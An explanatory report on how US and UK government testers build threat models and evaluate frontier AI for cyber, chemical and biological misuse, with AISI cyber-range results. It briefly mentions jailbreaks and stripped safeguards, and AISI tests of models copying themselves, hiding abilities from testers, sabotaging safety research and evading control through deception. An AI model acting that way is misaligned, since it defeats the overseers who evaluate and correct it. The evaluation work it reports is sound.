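# Threat models in government testing and release of frontier AI

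## What a capability threat model is

Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, the company and often a government body test whether the model could help someone do serious harm. This is usually called pre-deployment evaluation. In the United States, the government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In Britain, it is the AI Security Institute (AISI). Nobody can test a general-purpose model for every possible misuse, so testers start from a short list, mainly cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons.

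Each item on such a list is based on a threat model, which is a stated account of who might cause harm with the AI model, how they would do it, what help the model would give them, and how severe the harm would be. The term comes from security work and is older than these AI systems; a bank, for example, can write a threat model for its vault. A tester whose threat model involves lone amateurs will run different tests from one whose threat model involves foreign intelligence services, and the two may reach opposite verdicts on the same AI model.

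### The parts of a threat model

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide from the U.S. AI Safety Institute (since renamed CAISI), asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. A profile describes the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the AI model's abilities are relevant to each task, and the harm itself. Listing the target separately helps because only some targets can be repaired. An assessor also needs a baseline of what the same attacker could do without the new model.

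A threat model might, for example, involve a gang of five criminals who extort money from companies. Their target is a mid-sized firm that has fallen behind on software updates. Their route is to find a weakness in the firm's software, turn it into a working attack, enter the network, lock the firm's files and demand payment. If the new AI model is very good at finding weaknesses but mediocre at everything else, it makes only the first step easier. The severity is some weeks of lost business for one firm, or far more if hundreds of hospitals run the same software. The baseline is the help the gang already has from search engines, attack tools that anyone can buy, and older AI models.

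Changing one part of a threat model changes the assessment. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that a criminal organisation and a nation state would use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways, so this one ability needs two profiles. It also warns that AI may help with only some of the tasks in a chain. If the criminal organisation's main difficulty is collecting a ransom without getting caught, a better tool for finding flaws adds less danger than its test score suggests.

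### Six attributes of an attacker

"Criminal gang" is still a vague description. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes defining attackers by six attributes, each with four or five tiers. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a five-person criminal group much like the one just described.

| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The gang of five |
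|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill at using, hosting or altering AI models | Types prompts into existing services | Extends what the field thinks possible | Builds tools and workflows around models |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field without AI | None | Intuitive mastery | Knows the concepts, can follow instructions |
| Organisational capacity | Structure of the group | One person or a tiny cluster | Institution with its own memory | A few people, informal leader |
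| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and systems already at hand | What the public can get | Large permanent facilities | Its own purpose-built systems |
| Financial capacity | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time horizon | Duration, preparation included | Under a day | Over six months | A day to a week |

The main argument for using these attributes is that they vary independently. Zhang's other example is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone and has under $1,000, but has expertise and months of time. An AI model that recites textbook facts adds little to what this person knows, so it is more useful to test whether the model helps with planning. The gang has money and technical skill but knows little about its victims, so a test of factual help suits it better. A policy that described both as "moderately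 capable actors" would not show that they call for different tests.

The evidence for the tiers is uneven. Zhang based the money tiers partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The time tiers combine how long terrorists planned with how long hackers stayed inside a network undetected, which Zhang admits are different phases of an attack. Placing an attacker in a tier also takes judgement. The gang in the example rents its infrastructure, yet Zhang puts it in a tier reserved for attackers who own and control theirs. The taxonomy began as a master's project and has not yet been shown to work in a real evaluation.

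Zhang's survey of current practice is easier to trust because anyone can check it against the published policies. Twelve developers had published frontier safety policies by 21 April 2026. Magic, a small AI coding company, described a cyber attacker most fully, as a talented undergraduate-level programmer with three months and a million dollars of computing. Microsoft referred to "low-skilled" actors without defining the term. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker, and Anthropic described several for biological and chemical weapons but none for cyberattacks. Companies may keep fuller profiles private, but outsiders who read the test results cannot tell which attacker the testers had in mind.

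### From threat model to release decision

Testers turn a threat model into a test by picking tasks from the chain and setting conditions that match the attacker. They may give the AI model automated questions and exercises, ask experts to play the attacker (red-teaming), or run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the AI model with people who do not. For the gang, a reasonable test would give the AI model realistic software in a sealed environment and count the flaws it finds.

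Even here, the attacker's profile matters, because it affects how many attempts at each flaw testers should give the AI model. A rich and patient attacker can pay for a hundred attempts rather than five. Zhang cites work by AISI in which AI models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they had a larger computing budget, so a test with a small budget understates what a well-funded attacker would achieve. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises testers to draw out the best performance they can and to allow for any remaining gap between their own resources and the attacker's.

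The score is then compared with a capability threshold, the level of measured ability at which extra safeguards, review or restricted release begin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, say a threshold should take the form of an if-then pair, in which an indicator of control must reach a set level if an indicator of risk does. For the gang, the pair might be that if the AI model finds usable flaws in more than a fifth of the test programs, its safeguards must hold against a skilled red team for two hundred hours. If the developer cannot then meet the safeguard requirement, it should pause.

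Such pairs make sense only if someone has first decided how much risk is acceptable, as a probability and a severity. Companies are weakest at this step. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve company frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, which leaves the decision to whoever interprets those words at the time. The study graded written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

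Crossing a threshold does not by itself determine whether a model can be released. Under the U.S. AI Safety Institute guide, the developer next tests whether attackers can get past the safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and leaves a margin of safety for what attackers will learn after release. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer narrows or delays the release. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that capability is an incomplete guide to release decisions. Two equally capable models can need different release policies if attackers can easily find a substitute for one, or if defenders can act faster on what one of them finds.

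### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the AI model than with the tools they already had. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing tools and models allow. Suppose a gang breaks into 10 of every 100 firms it tries with ordinary hacking tools, and into 30 with the new AI model. The uplift is 20 firms per 100. If a free AI model already on the internet would let the gang break into 27, the new release adds only 3, so the marginal risk is small even though the uplift over ordinary tools is large.

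According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts broadly agreed by early 2025 that marginal risk was the right measure for AI models that anyone can download. But the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare AI models with what is already available.

Marginal risk also differs between attackers, which Commey expresses with a formula. Let *q* be the useful ability that a release would give an attacker, and let λ be the yearly rate at which that attacker would otherwise find a substitute, such as by theft or from a foreign developer. After *t* years, the release has added, on average, *q* × e^(−λt). An attacker who would find a substitute in about a year (λ = 0.95) gains only 39% of *q* after one year. A casual attacker with no other source (λ close to 0) gains nearly all of it. Withholding an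 AI model therefore slows amateurs more than it slows a capable state.

Under this measure, every release raises the baseline for the next, so many small increases in risk can add up to a large one without any single developer crossing a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already judge their risk relative to competitors, and they warn that this could weaken standards across companies.

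### What a test can establish

An AI model "fails" a test of this kind when it shows the dangerous ability. One clear success shows that the ability exists, but a hundred unsuccessful attempts show only that these testers did not bring it out with the prompts, tools and time they had, and someone else still may. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but "cannot show" safety, a remark that Zhang takes as a starting point. In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that despite extensive testing it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could help moderately resourced states with weapons of mass destruction.

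Developers still rely on passed tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the standard argument for releasing a system, which is that it lacks certain dangerous abilities and so cannot cause a catastrophe. The argument is only as good as the search for those abilities. It also weakens over time, because users find new tools and techniques after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some faults of AI agents may appear only in real use.

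Tests can also raise false alarms. The U.S. AI Safety Institute cautions that an early benchmark that takes little effort to run may suggest a dangerous ability that disappears under more realistic conditions. But evaluators have reason to follow up a false alarm with a better test, while they usually stop investigating when a result is falsely reassuring.

### Forms of release

Developers can choose among several levels of access when releasing an AI model. The most closed option is internal use, where only the developer's staff can run the model, though theft and rogue employees remain a danger. A developer can also give access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. This is a defender-first release if the developer picks partners because they can repair or protect likely targets.

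General access with safeguards is the form of release most people know. Anyone can use the AI model through a website or a paid connection, but it runs on computers that the developer or its hosting partners control. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten filters, close accounts or withdraw the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, copy and alter. Because the developer cannot take them back, Zhang treats publishing the weights as the critical boundary.

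A developer can move through these forms in stages. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with a limited audience, such as security professionals who fix bugs, and widening access later.

### Three places to reduce a danger

In the example of the gang and the firm with outdated software, measures against the crime could act on the target, the AI model's safeguards or the surrounding world. The firm could remove the weakness by installing the missing update. The AI developer could train its model to refuse the gang's requests, or add a classifier, a second program that blocks them. People outside both companies could make the crime harder or less profitable with offline backups, network monitoring and police work.

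A patchable hazard is a danger that people can remove by repairing the thing attacked. Many software flaws are patchable, and once a firm fixes one, no attacker can exploit it, whichever AI model they use. Disease is not a patchable hazard, because nobody can repair the human body in a way that protects it from infection in general.

Safeguards protect only against misuse of the AI model they are applied to, and they are often brittle. A jailbreak, sometimes just a reworded request, can get past them, and a skilled user can remove them from an open-weight model. In Commey's analysis, removable safeguards can still be worth having because they deter casual misusers who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

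When the target can't be repaired, protection depends more on defenses outside it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives the example of companies that make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences. A defense like this has to work every time someone tests it, whereas a repair has to work only once on each machine.

Installing a fix even once on each machine is difficult. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses 63 days as the average time that software companies need to fix a known flaw on their systems. The fix can also help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old program with the new one.

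### When a head start helps defenders

Security researchers have long given defenders a head start through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software maker about a flaw privately and publish it only after allowing time for a fix, commonly 90 days. Defender-first release applies the same idea to the AI model that finds the flaws. Landolt and colleagues built a mathematical game to see when this is worthwhile. The defender has more steps to complete than the attacker, who must find a flaw and turn it into a working attack. The defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

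For this reason, giving both sides a better AI model helps the defender little. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency in the game rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses fell only from 13.8 to 13.2 (one unit is a week of unhindered attack on one flaw). When only the defender had the newer model for a time, losses fell to 9.5 and attack frequency to 0.26. A panel of AI-simulated experts estimated the abilities used in the game, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the exact figures.

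The game also assumes that attackers stay a generation behind until the developer chooses to release. Commey drops that assumption. Let defenders put their protection in place at a yearly rate μ, let attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and let the private window last τ years. The chance that a defender finishes before attackers catch up and before the window closes is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

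If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window works about 11% of the time, and extending it forever barely helps. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, the same window works about 70% of the time. Commey chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a real release, but they show why the length of a head start means little without knowing what the recipients can get done in it. Coverage also matters, since early access for fifty large firms doesn't help a small hospital unless the repairs reach its machines.

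In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a system that the attacker reaches before the defender stays compromised, and keeps costing its owner money, until someone repairs it. Faster repair therefore reduces the loss even when the attacker gets there first.

If defenders can neither fix the target nor put up any other protection, μ is zero, and so is the chance of a useful head start, however long the window lasts. Early access to an AI model with dangerous biological abilities could still help if its recipients used it to improve, for example, the screening of DNA orders. The speed of that work would then replace the speed of patching in the formula.

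## How the US testing centre chose cyber, biological and chemical risks

The United States has kept much the same short list of feared AI misuses since 2023, although the presidency has changed hands and the testing office has been renamed twice. Officials have said little about why they put those misuses on the list.

The list goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023 and President Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. It dealt with "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, broadly trained AI models good at tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute quotes in its draft guide on misuse: models that make it much easier for non-experts to develop or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; models that automatically find and exploit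 software flaws in a wide range of targets; and models that evade human control through deception.

These examples contain parts of a threat model. In the weapons example, the attacker is a non-expert. The cyber example includes a route and a range of targets but no attacker, so it could apply to anyone from a teenager to a foreign army. The control example doesn't need a human attacker.

### From the 2023 order to the present list

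The same order led to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute's draft guide of January 2025 narrowed the subject to deliberate misuse, not accidents. It also covered a harm that was already happening, the use of AI to make sexual images of children and intimate images of real people without their consent. But it gave separate appendices to only two subjects: cyber misuse, and chemical and biological misuse. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* calls these "high-priority" domains. So the three risks that now dominate American testing already stood out in the last days of the Biden administration.

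In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been justified as national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The department told the renamed centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also told the centre to check AI systems from adversary countries for backdoors (hidden malicious behaviour) and foreign influence, track international competition in AI, and resist foreign regulation the department considered burdensome to American companies.

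| Risk | Examples in the 2023 order | Draft guide, January 2025 | Mandate, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Named | Named, with an appendix | Named |
| Biological weapons | Named | Named, with an appendix | Named |
| Chemical weapons | Named | Named, in the same appendix as biology | Named |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Named, no appendix | Not named |
| AI evading human control | Named | Outside its main subject | Not named |
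| Abusive sexual images | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Backdoors and influence in adversaries' AI | Not named | Outside its main subject | Named |

The words "such as" leave the centre free to test for other risks, so officials chose not to emphasise the risks missing from the last column, but the centre may still study them. By late October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, replaces "AI" with "SI" throughout but still emphasises the same three risks.

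Lutnick's statement comes closest to giving a reason with the word "demonstrable", which it does not define. If the word means that a tester can show the danger in an experiment, it fits cyberattacks very well, because an AI model can attack real software in a sealed environment without hurting anyone. It fits chemical and biological weapons much less well. Five months earlier, the U.S. AI Safety Institute had warned that realistically imitating an attacker may be too dangerous or unethical, and gave making a volatile substance as an example. Testers of chemical and biological risk therefore mostly use substitutes for the real task, such as expert questions.

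The draft guide gives a better reason for the choice, though not as a justification of the list. Knowledge about chemical and biological weapons is scarce and often closely guarded, and an AI company may have nobody who can judge whether an answer would really help. Governments do have such people. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, similarly wrote in May 2026 that technology companies could not carry out tests tied to national security on their own. On this view, a government should test where it knows something the developer does not. That would also favour testing for nuclear risks, so it doesn't fully explain the list either.

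Budget may also have influenced the choice. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), a story by the Associated Press, puts the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An office of that size cannot test for everything, and it has other duties. The centre's five focus areas, which NIST (2026) presented in March, included spreading AI through the American economy, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of the five mentioned weapons or criminals, although "secure deployment" could include some work on those threats.

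### What the draft guide asks for

The guide, NIST AI 800-1, gives the fullest public account of how the American government thinks a list of threats should be drawn up. It is voluntary, and it asks developers for threat profiles and explains how to develop them.

Before training a model, a developer looks at "proxy models", AI models already in use that have similar abilities to the planned one. If people have used last year's model to write malicious software, that is evidence that they will try to do the same with this year's. The developer then writes the threat profiles, drawing on real data, case studies or expert opinion, and estimates how likely and how bad each harm would be. The estimate should account for how many people might want to do the harm, what they are capable of, and what already stands in their way, such as limits on access to physical materials.

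The institute also asks the developer to keep a written record of its profiles, how it selected them, why it judged their coverage sufficient, and how it plans to add more. Where possible, the developer should compare its past predictions with what happened after similar models were released. This would be one of the best ways to keep the list accurate, because the developer could then replace a threat that has not appeared for several years with one that has.

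In the statements announcing its list, the government did not explain how it chose these risks. The guide does not require it to, because the guide is addressed to companies, but it is fair to ask a public testing office "how these threat profiles were selected" too.

NIST's guide to the misuse risks of dual-use AI models has not got past its second draft, as far as the public record shows. More than 70 experts commented on the first draft of July 2024, and NIST took comments on the second until 15 March 2025. A year later, the guide's web page still offered no final version. Werner (2024), in *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, has since added a note that the project was still active in August 2025, which is weak evidence but the only evidence that work continued. Meanwhile, the centre moved on to a different guide, NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices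 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as a draft on making automated tests valid, transparent and reproducible, with comments due by 31 March 2026. That work is useful for running tests properly, but doing so does not ensure that they test for the right danger.

### The agreements of May 2026

Companies voluntarily give the centre access to unreleased AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to this in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 the centre added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and America's AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that the OpenAI and Anthropic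 partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda of understanding.

Under the agreements, the centre can evaluate AI models before release and again afterwards, and do joint research with the developers. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not break that number down by company or type of risk, so it is unclear how much of the work concerned biology and how much concerned cyberattack. The arrangement is voluntary, so companies choose whether to hand over a model and whether to change anything after the test.

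Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. When an ordinary model refuses to explain how to get past a hard step in making a weapon, the tester can't tell whether it could have answered. Asking the same question with the safeguards off shows what someone who stole the model, or a user with a good jailbreak, might get out of it. The result will overstate the danger to the public from releasing the model with strong safeguards, so testers need to measure the safeguards separately before anyone can draw conclusions about release.

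Government experts outside the centre can also take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that the centre convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which goes beyond the centre's 2025 mandate to lead unclassified evaluations. Classified work lets weapons specialists compare an AI model's answers with knowledge they cannot put in a public test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test.

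The agreements were a change in policy for the Trump administration, which had earlier removed AI security reviews that it called too burdensome. Cybersecurity Dive attributes the change to Anthropic's announcement that its Claude Mythos model was too good at finding serious software flaws to be released publicly. If that is right, one model's ability to find software flaws did more to shape federal testing than the list of domains had. NIST has since removed its press release on the agreements, according to an editor's note in Cybersecurity Dive, but the opening paragraphs survive in a bulletin that NIST emailed.

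### Lynch's objection

Devin Lynch, a former cyber policy director in the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, responded to the agreements on LinkedIn. "Capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them," he wrote, adding that the centre would have to "define, and publish, what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with." Cybersecurity Dive found it unclear what standards the centre would apply.

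The objection is a good one, because "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" is a list of subjects that specifies no attackers, targets or levels of harm. In that respect it is vaguer than the 2023 order, which at least mentioned non-experts. As with company policies that describe no attacker, readers can't tell whether a reassuring result on "biosecurity" concerns an untrained student or a state laboratory.

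Lynch asked what the centre was testing for, and it could answer without publishing the test questions. There are reasons to keep some details secret. A detailed account of the tasks that worry the government could guide attackers, and developers can train their models on any test they have seen. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guide accepted that developers might share sensitive records only with national security authorities.

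Officials do not appear to have replied to Lynch directly. A partial answer of sorts came in October 2026, when Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its February 2025 research partnership with the centre. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company had asked which area of national security to begin with and the government chose chemistry, but he did not say why (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

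The attacker in DualChem is a novice who uses a chatbot to make something harmful. Experts wrote 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. The questions have ambiguous uses rather than openly harmful ones, because a careful attacker would not reveal a bad purpose. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. It tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research, had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

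These results are better evidence about safeguards than about uplift. Scale describes DualChem as a measure of how much a novice gains, but the benchmark scores only the model's answers. Measuring a novice's gain would take an uplift trial with human participants. DualChem does show that a testing body can publish the attacker it assumes, the domain it tests and its results while keeping the test itself private.

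### Limits on what the centre publishes

A month after the May agreements, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed this from a report that relied on several unnamed people familiar with the matter. A footnote in a letter from the Office of Senator Ted Budd (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* article of 9 June by Amrith Ramkumar.

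Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser on 30 June, asking them to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He did not object to secrecy as such, and he supported a role for the National Security Agency, which Executive Order 14409 had just brought into classified cyber testing. Budd refers only to "reports" of the halt, so his letter shows that he took them seriously but does not confirm them.

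The instruction did not stop all publication. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), an evaluation of a Chinese model. NIST lists a joint item with the British institute above that assessment, which suggests that the joint item came out later. An instruction that covered American models but not Chinese ones would fit this pattern, but nobody has published its text. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press said without qualification that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

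The centre's independence had also weakened by then. One director lasted four days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (20 July 2026), and the head of NIST has since also been acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others think a closer tie to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to give the centre a basis in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

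Outsiders have tried to obtain the testing criteria through the courts. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026 over documents on its voluntary AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, where Lynch once worked, wrote to the group in early November and declined to hand over key documents.

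## How the UK AI Security Institute chooses and measures risks

Britain's AISI publishes far more about its tests than the American centre does. It reports which AI models it tested for hacking ability, how many attempts each one had and how far each one got. It also reports what it left out, which matters because its best-known test uses a network that nobody is defending.

### The choice of risks

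AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, began testing leading AI models in November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the tests cover "domains critical to national security and public safety". The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* names cyber, chemistry and biology among these domains, the same three that the US Commerce Department picked out. This criterion is sensible but broad enough to justify testing for almost any serious danger.

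In practice, AISI tests for more risks than its American counterpart. It has also tested whether AI models can copy themselves to other machines, hide their abilities from testers, sabotage safety research, persuade people and assist fraud. Several of these tests concern AI escaping human control, which the American mandate of June 2025 doesn't mention. AISI can presumably cover more risks partly because its budget is about eight times that of the American centre.

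The government changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025. Its director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in December 2025 that the new name reflected a "clearer, more focused remit". Judging by the institute's publications, the change shifted its emphasis more than its range of subjects. Crime seems to have become more prominent. In mid-2025 the institute explained how it would track criminal uses of AI, and later that year it described its work against AI-generated sexual images of children. The institute continued to study social questions too. Its researchers had studied whether people want AI to be more human-like in September 2024, and in June 2026 they published a test of whether chatbots disclose that they are AI. It also kept funding research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

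### Influence over a release

AISI gets advanced models "under voluntary agreements", according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. A company can therefore withhold a model from AISI, or release it regardless of what AISI finds. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a staff member said the institute often had only a brief window before release to learn as much as it could. The section on GPT-5.6 covers an American request to test models before AISI does.

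For example, before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI received a near-final version and another that refused fewer cyber requests. AISI found that the model could sometimes complete a long simulated attack. OpenAI reported the finding in its system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, and released GPT-5.5 with added restrictions on the riskiest cyber work. OpenAI's own safety advisory group judged the safeguards sufficient.

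AISI can also reduce harm by warning the likely victims. It shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on protecting their computers. A firm can act on that advice even if the AI developer changes nothing.

### What a cyber range is

AISI's cyber tests have become harder as AI models have improved. It began in 2023 by questioning chatbots, then moved to "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. The institute has 96 of these tasks and grades them by the experience a person would need to solve them. Apprentice tasks suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, and expert tasks usually require more than ten.

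A capture-the-flag task tests one or two skills in isolation, whereas a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines. To test this ability, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses arranged so that each successful step makes the next one possible. Its main range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. A separate range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

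The weaknesses are ordinary, such as outdated software, badly configured machines and reused passwords, so the range is reasonably similar to the firm in the earlier example of the five-person gang. But the exercise starts with the attacker already inside, so it doesn't test whether the attacker could break in.

AISI also gives the AI model other favourable conditions. It switches off the developer's cyber classifiers and, until the summer of 2026, it let models on the ranges use the open internet. It also allows 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of such an attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. With $50,000, the bottom of its budget tier, the gang could pay for nearly 600 attempts. A small criminal group could therefore afford the testing budget, but only an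 attacker who had stolen the model or found a very good jailbreak could avoid the classifiers.

### Measuring the length of a task

AISI also tracks how long a task an AI model can complete alone. It measures each capture-the-flag task's length by the time a human expert would take. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

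To describe the trend, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering.

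The next models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat the earlier trend, but AISI's tasks are too short to show by how much. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

For these estimates, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what it allows on a cyber range, so that it can compare old and new models on equal terms. Because of this limit, the estimates understate what a well-funded attacker could do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length.

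### Results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and later models

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert capture-the-flag tasks; before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. It got stuck on Cooling Tower, though in the office systems rather than the industrial ones.

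GPT-5.5 was close behind. It solved 66.7% of the expert tasks on a single attempt (with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points) and 90.5% at least once in five attempts. AISI judged it the strongest model overall on its capture-the-flag tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error.

GPT-5.5 has three different published scores on the range. OpenAI's system card gives one completion in ten attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives two, from AISI's announcement at the end of April, and AISI gave three in May. The tests may have used different versions of the model, since a chart caption in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* refers to a variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber. Chance could also explain the differences. A model with a true success rate of 20% will finish once, twice or three times in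 about 77% of ten-attempt tests. Small differences in these scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking models.

In May AISI also reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. That rise could partly be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed that range before. Both versions had the same name, and a developer that tests only an early version could miss an improvement of this size.

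| Model | Published | Completed The Last Ones | Average steps, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | April and May 2026 | 1, 2 or 3 of 10 | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | — |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

These results are evidence of how long a head start lasts. According to Axios, Anthropic had expected another company to need six to eighteen months to release a model with similar cyber ability. OpenAI released one within weeks.

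By July, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The joint study found that Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. However, Kimi K3 did finish once, and its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting the task.

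Completing the range once does not show that a model can break well-made software, because finishing it takes persistence with common weaknesses. In the same study, the testers also asked Kimi K3 to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. It never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41.

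### From a range to a defended network

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because its test ranges have no active defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.

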